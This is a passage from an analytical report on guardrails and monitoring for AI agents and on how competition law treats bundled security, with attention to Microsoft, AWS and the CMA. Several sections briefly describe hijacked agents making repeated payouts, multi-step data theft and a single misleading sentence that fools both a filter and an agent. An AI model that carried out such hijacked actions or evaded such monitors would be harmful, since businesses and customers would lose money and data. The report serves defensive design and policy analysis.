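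Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that guardrails on other companies' commercial models blocked its investigation because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, concludes that controls a team does not operate itself "fail on someone else's schedule".

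### When the servers go down

Guardrails from one supplier can also fail together in an ordinary outage. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that manages network addresses for Amazon's DynamoDB database made the database unreachable in AWS's northern Virginia region. Other AWS services that relied on it also failed, and some customers could not sign in to AWS for part of the outage.

A control fails closed if it blocks actions when it breaks, and fails open if it lets them through. An agent on the same servers as its gateway will often stop when the gateway does, which is inconvenient but safe. A partial failure is more dangerous because the agent may keep running while its log is down, or while the administrator who wants to shut it off cannot sign in. A customer can prepare by keeping an emergency stop outside the supplier's systems, such as a way to cancel the agent's password at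 the payment system.

In these terms, AWS's request limit fails open, while the rule checker in Strands fails closed by default. Failing open is risky because agents can cause the fault themselves, as they did when they overloaded OpenAI's package service. But failing closed causes more downtime with each supplier added to the chain. If a request must pass two gateways that each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, the agent is unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 for one gateway. A retailer might accept that downtime for refunds but let its agent keep answering questions about opening hours during an outage.

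### The case for one supplier

A company that supplies the agent, its guardrails and its servers can see an attack from beginning to end. In a data theft, for example, an agent might read an email, look up a customer's file and send a message to a new address. Each step may look normal to the company that records it, and the theft is apparent only when the steps are viewed together. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were investigating the same incident only after they compared stolen credentials. A company with both sets of logs might have made the connection sooner.

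A single supplier can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once. If 1,000 companies run their own gateways and take a median of 43 days to fix a critical flaw, as companies did in 2025, they are exposed for a combined 21,500 days or more. A platform that installs the fix for everyone within a day limits the total to 1,000 days. An independent firm that hosts its customers' gateways can do the same, but a customer with several suppliers has to wait for each one to fix its own part.

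A retailer with one contract also knows whom to call when something fails and whom to hold liable, whereas three suppliers can blame one another. With fewer connections, there are fewer passwords to steal and settings to get wrong. For a small company without security staff, these advantages may outweigh a somewhat higher ρ.

The benefits of having a single supplier depend on how well that supplier is organised. OpenAI owned both the agents and the package service, yet the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not understand the significance of the message board that another team had seen in May. Central repair is also risky, because a bad update reaches everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did. A single responsible company is easier to hold to account only if someone else can check its records.

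### Dividing the work between suppliers

A customer can keep many of these advantages by leaving isolation to the host and giving another company one of the remaining tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security aim. One company can build some of that independence, as OpenAI is doing by adding two separate layers of network isolation. An outside supplier adds different staff and commercial interests.

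AWS's harness already lets an outside firm approve or reject each tool call while the host enforces the decision. This protects against a mistake in the host's policy software, but not against a host that ignores the decision or leaves open another way to call the tools. The customer also has to decide what happens when the outside firm is unreachable.

Log review is easier to separate because it does not delay the agent. The host sends a copy of each record to an outside reviewer as soon as the gateway creates it, and neither the agent nor the host can alter that copy. The reviewer cannot prevent the first bad refund, but it can limit how many follow. If a hijacked agent pays out $400 every ten minutes, a reviewer that stops it within an hour keeps the loss to about $2,400, compared with $345,600 after six days. The reviewer needs permission to read records and suspend the agent, but not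 to make payments, so an attacker who breaks into its systems gains little control over money. The attacker could still read the logs, which may contain customers' personal details.

Customers should also check what the second supplier depends on. If an outside filter uses the same model as the agent and runs in the same AWS region, the same misleading sentence could work on both, and the same outage could stop both.

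## How competition law treats bundled security

Competition law is meant to protect customers by keeping suppliers in competition. To break up a security bundle, an authority has to show that the bundle harms competition, even if everyone agrees that its guardrail is poor.

### What an authority has to prove

American courts long condemned a tie automatically if the two products were separate, the seller had market power in the tying product, customers had no choice but to take the tied product from that seller, and the tie affected a substantial amount of trade. Courts treat products as separate if enough customers would want to buy the tied one on its own. Permission checks are probably a separate product, since PolicyLayer sells them without servers, but isolation between customers on a shared server probably is not, because only the host can supply it.

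In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington considered whether Microsoft had engaged in illegal tying by building its browser into Windows. The court held that such tying should not be automatically illegal for software on which other programs run, because adding a feature may improve the product. It sent the claim back to the lower court, where the government would have to prove that the harm to competition in browsers outweighed the benefits. The government dropped the claim that September.

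Microsoft still lost on part of the browser's design, because the government had also accused it of illegally maintaining its Windows monopoly. On that charge, the government must first show that the conduct harms competition. If the company then offers a justification, the government must rebut it or show that the harm is greater. Microsoft had left the browser off the list of programs that users could remove, and had mixed browser code with Windows code so that deleting the browser would damage the system. It lost on both decisions because it gave no adequate reason for either. In some situations, Windows also opened Microsoft's browser even when the user had chosen another. Microsoft won on that point because it gave technical reasons, such as its help system needing features that the rival browser lacked, and the government did not rebut them.

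The European Union's test for tying comes from the European Commission's 2004 decision on the media player in Windows, which the EU's General Court upheld in 2007. The Commission had to show that the player and Windows were separate products, that Microsoft was dominant in operating systems, that customers could not get Windows without the player, and that this foreclosed competition. Microsoft could then try to show an objective justification. The bundle counted as a tie even though customers paid nothing extra for the player and could install another. A free guardrail that comes with every server could therefore be a tie in Europe even if customers can ignore it.

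AWS would be a difficult target under either test. The British competition authority's 2025 cloud inquiry found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the UK market. European courts presume dominance at 50 per cent, and the US Supreme Court found 30 per cent too little in a 1984 case about a hospital. AWS customers can also use other companies' gateways. If an authority argued that the gateway is the tying product because it runs only on AWS, it would have to show that AWS has market power in gateways, where AWS is a newcomer. Microsoft is more exposed because so many companies already depend on Windows and Office.

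### Security as a justification

Courts accept that some products work better when one company designs them together, but they have been much less willing to accept that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A European court rejected a similar argument in 1991 from Hilti, which sold nail guns and tried to make customers buy its nails too. Hilti said that rivals' nails were unsafe. The court replied that British authorities enforced product safety law, and that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considered dangerous.

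A vendor can more easily justify bundling while its technology is new. Jerrold Electronics, an early maker of cable television equipment, sold only complete systems with a service contract. In 1960, an American court decided that this was reasonable while the technology was new and a few failures could ruin the industry's reputation, but not once the industry had matured. An agent platform could make the same argument today for requiring its own guardrail, but it would have to show that outside products cause failures.

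A host has a strong justification for keeping other firms out of the layer that isolates its customers from one another. Its justification for refusing to consult an outside policy service before each tool call would be weaker, because it could require that service to prove its identity and pass a test.

The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, a lobby group that opposes Microsoft's licensing terms, suggests a simple test for telling real security measures from pretexts. According to its *CFSL Submission on Invitation to Comment* (2026), a real measure applies to the vendor's own products on equivalent terms and restricts rivals no more than its purpose requires. Requiring equal terms would work well for Windows antivirus, where Defender and its rivals could use the same interface, but it works badly for isolation, where the host needs access that nobody else gets. Unequal treatment is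 therefore a good reason to ask the vendor for an explanation, but not proof that the explanation is false.

Neither the American nor the European test has an obvious place for harm that a hijacked agent does to third parties. Courts look mainly at competition and at the vendor's customers, and a supplier that loses money because a retailer's guardrail failed is neither a competitor nor a customer of the vendor.

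### Britain's investigation of Microsoft

British law has a process that requires less proof. Under a 2024 Act, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then write rules for it. The company must have a position of strategic significance and substantial, entrenched market power, which the CMA assesses by looking at least five years ahead. The CMA doesn't have to find wrongdoing, and it can write a rule to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. Each rule must be effective and proportionate. The Act lets a company defend conduct that breaks a rule if the benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition and depend on that conduct. Better security could count as a benefit.

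The CMA opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026, covering office software, PC and server operating systems, databases, and security software. The CMA's *Investigation Notice* lists the security products as Defender, Intune (which manages employees' devices), and the software related to Entra and Active Directory. Active Directory is Microsoft's older system for tracking a company's users and computers, and Entra ID is its cloud counterpart.

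The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) reports that between 20 and 30 million people at British organisations used Microsoft's Enterprise Mobility and Security suite in the 2025 financial year. The suite brought in $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or roughly $33 to $75 per user. Windows for personal computers earned less from British organisations, at $0.5 billion to $1 billion, so security is a substantial business for Microsoft as well as a way to make Windows attractive.

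The CMA set out several ways Microsoft might be holding rivals back. Microsoft's products may connect with one another through interfaces that outsiders cannot fully use, or share data about users and threats that outsiders do not get. Packages that include identity and security services may leave customers little reason to buy either from a specialist. Default settings may steer people towards Microsoft's products. The CMA also accepted that integration can improve security, and asked for evidence on how to balance these security benefits against openness.

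On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. It attributes Microsoft's strength to barriers to switching, including commercial practices and the advantages of integration (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The problems it identified include bundles of security software (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). These are provisional concerns about competition, not findings that customers would be safer with other products.

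The CMA also published a roadmap of possible next steps. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists security software, cloud licensing, interoperability and AI features in office software among them. Woollacott reports that the CMA plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose their AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Microsoft's Copilot assistant on equal terms.

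The CMA's list covers agents' guardrails mostly through identity. It includes Entra and Defender, which Agent 365 relies on. Agent 365 also relies on Purview, which holds audit records, but the list does not name Purview or Agent 365 itself. If the final decision followed the list closely, the CMA could set rules for how rivals connect to Entra but might have trouble extending them to the audit records. The CMA can change the list as evidence comes in.

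### What Microsoft and others told the CMA

Microsoft opposes designation. In its June response, it argued that it faces substantial competition in all five activities, and that customers combine suppliers in too many different ways for the CMA to treat the five as one. EconoTimes reports that after the October proposal, Microsoft added that the scope was too broad and that commercial success was not evidence of entrenched power. Microsoft also says that its products, including Copilot, work alongside competitors' products.

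Rivals say that using one Microsoft product leads customers to depend on others. According to the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, Microsoft includes Entra ID and Intune in its main business packages, E3 and E5, so customers come to think of them as free. The coalition also alleges that Entra ID connects to Active Directory through sign-in methods that Microsoft withholds from competitors. If this is true, a retailer that has kept its staff records in Active Directory for 20 years will find Entra ID the easiest system to add when it moves to the cloud, and will then find Entra the easiest place to register its agents. Its original choice of staff directory would have largely determined which identity system its agents use.

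An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) likewise told the CMA that Microsoft's identity, security, administration and AI services operate together, and that the CMA should assess them as one ecosystem. Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing and office software, supports designation too. All of these companies would gain from restrictions on Microsoft, so their agreement adds little to the evidence they provide. CCIA, a trade body for technology companies, considers a single investigation appropriate but asked the CMA to take the products' complexity into account when designing rules.

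Customers have more mixed interests. Some large organisations value how well Microsoft's security tools work with its office software, and would not want a remedy that weakened this integration. The CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) announced interviews with British customers about why they buy from Microsoft and whether they could switch. The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the legal deadline for a final decision.

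### Identity in the cloud

The CMA has treated cloud infrastructure more gently, deciding in March 2026 not to open similar investigations into AWS's and Microsoft's cloud services. The law firm Macfarlanes calls the decision a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The CMA explains in *Actions on cloud and business software* that both companies were taking steps to lower the fees for moving data out and to make their services work better with others.

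By October the CMA thought the companies could do more. On 19 November it sent out a questionnaire asking cloud developers how they use identity and access management and Kubernetes, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many servers. Every large cloud supports it, so a developer can move a program between clouds fairly easily, but usually has to rebuild its permissions because each cloud has its own system for controlling what a program may do. Moving an agent involves the same problem. The questionnaire is the CMA's most relevant step so far for agent platforms such as AWS's, which the Microsoft investigation doesn't cover.

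### Unbundling Teams

Europe's first attempt to unbundle a Microsoft product had almost no effect. The 2004 decision required Microsoft to sell a version of Windows without the media player but let it charge the same price for both versions. Computer makers and shops in Europe ordered fewer than 2,000 copies of the version without the player in the first months, while ordinary Windows XP sold in the tens of millions.

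The European Commission examined Microsoft's inclusion of Teams, its chat and meeting program, in its office packages after Slack, a competitor, complained in 2020. In September 2025 the Commission accepted legally binding commitments from Microsoft, which must sell the packages without Teams at a lower price. After competitors commented on its first offer, Microsoft increased the price difference by 50% for some packages. It must also let rival programs connect to its office software and let customers take their Teams data elsewhere. The commitments on connections and data last ten years, and the others last seven. Microsoft has applied the commitments worldwide, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority notes that nobody can enforce them in Britain.

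A remedy like the Teams commitments would require agent platforms to offer hosting at a lower price without the permission gateway, let outside gateways connect, and let customers export their rules. The cases differ because a customer who takes the discount might not buy another gateway. An office without Teams needs another way to hold meetings, but an agent can keep making payments without a gateway. The Teams case also took five years from complaint to commitments, and the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing cites it as proof that late intervention is ineffective. In that time, a customer of an agent platform could accumulate hundreds of policies.

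### Europe's rules on switching and cloud gatekeepers

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025, whether or not their current provider is dominant. A customer has to give at most two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep security high throughout the move, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching.

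The Act helps customers move policies as well as data, since its introduction counts security settings and access rights among the digital assets they may take with them. The strongest duty, to help the customer get equivalent functions at the new provider, applies only to basic infrastructure such as rented servers. A permission gateway would probably fall under the lighter rules for other services, which require open interfaces and an export in a common format. The retailer could therefore demand an export of its $500 refund rule, but the old provider would not have to make the rule work elsewhere. The ban on charges would barely reduce the retailer's $300,000 bill for leaving, most of which pays for its own rewriting, testing and audits.

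The European Commission can impose further duties on companies it designates as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Microsoft is already a gatekeeper for Windows. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should also be gatekeepers for cloud computing, and aimed to finish in about a year. It also opened an investigation into whether the Act's rules suit cloud services. One rule bars a gatekeeper from requiring customers of one of its major platform services to subscribe to another. The rule covers only certain types of service, such as operating systems and cloud computing, so it might not apply to a permission gateway, which might be too small to count as one on its own.

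### The American inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a broad inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024, covering cloud computing, software licensing, AI and security products. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency had sent formal demands for information to several of Microsoft's competitors. Some of its questions concerned the bundling of AI, security and identity software with Windows and Office, much the same issues the CMA is examining.

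In June 2026 the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing still listed the outcome in the United States as pending. The FTC cannot designate Microsoft and write rules for it, so to impose a remedy that Microsoft opposed, it would have to bring a case and meet a test like the one from 2001. That would include answering any technical reasons Microsoft gave for combining its products.

### Five remedies compared

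An authority that found a harmful security bundle could choose among several remedies, each of which could leave someone less protected.

| Remedy | Who could be less protected | How the vendor could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate price for the security part | Customers that drop the guardrail to save money, and people their agents then harm | Make the price difference tiny |
| Equal technical access for rivals | Customers of a careless rival that gains deep access | Release interfaces late, charge for them, or give its own product extra data |
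| Exportable policies and logs | Customers that move rules without testing them | Export the text without the tool names and identity data that give it meaning |
| Compulsory free baseline | Customers that stop paying for something better | Define the baseline narrowly and put new protections in a paid tier |
| Independent testing | Customers facing attacks that the test leaves out | Tune the guardrail to the test |

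Of these remedies, a separate price is the riskiest for safety if an authority uses it alone. Suppose 1,000 customers have a bundled guardrail that stops 80 per cent of attacks, and 100 of them drop it for a discount and run their agents with no guardrail. If an independent product stops 95 per cent, at least 534 of the others would have to switch to it for the platform as a whole to be as safe as before. The authority could avoid this by limiting the discount to customers that connect another guardrail. It should also require the discount to be at least what the vendor spends on supplying the guardrail.

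Equal access should improve safety more reliably, because customers keep the guardrail they have until they find a better one, but authorities must supervise it closely. The 2004 decision also ordered Microsoft to give makers of rival servers the information their products needed to work with Windows. In 2008 the Commission fined the company €899 million, later cut to €860 million, for charging unreasonable prices for that information. An authority can reduce the danger from careless rivals by requiring every product, including the vendor's own, to pass the same security test. Limiting access to a narrow interface, like the one Microsoft has built for antivirus products outside the Windows kernel, also reduces the damage when a product fails.

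An export format would do little for a customer's safety at first. It would help later, because the customer could more believably threaten to leave and outside investigators could read the logs after an attack. The format should include the list of tools, the source of each fact about the caller and a set of past decisions for testing.

A compulsory free baseline would protect the most customers soonest. It could also strengthen the vendor's bundle, which the authority set out to weaken. Letting rivals' products replace any part of the baseline except isolation would limit that effect. But competition authorities may not be the right bodies to set the baseline. The CMA's rules must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Free logs might serve trust and transparency, but a general standard for agent security fits better in cybersecurity law.

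Independent testing doesn't directly remove anyone's protection, though a good score may make customers overconfident. The testers would need to change their attacks often and use the settings that customers actually get, or the vendor could submit a specially hardened version. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results, so an authority would have to cancel those terms. The authority could also use the tests to enforce equal access. If a rival's gateway stops 95 per cent of planted attacks on its own servers but only 70 per cent when connected to the vendor's platform, the authority would know to investigate that connection first.
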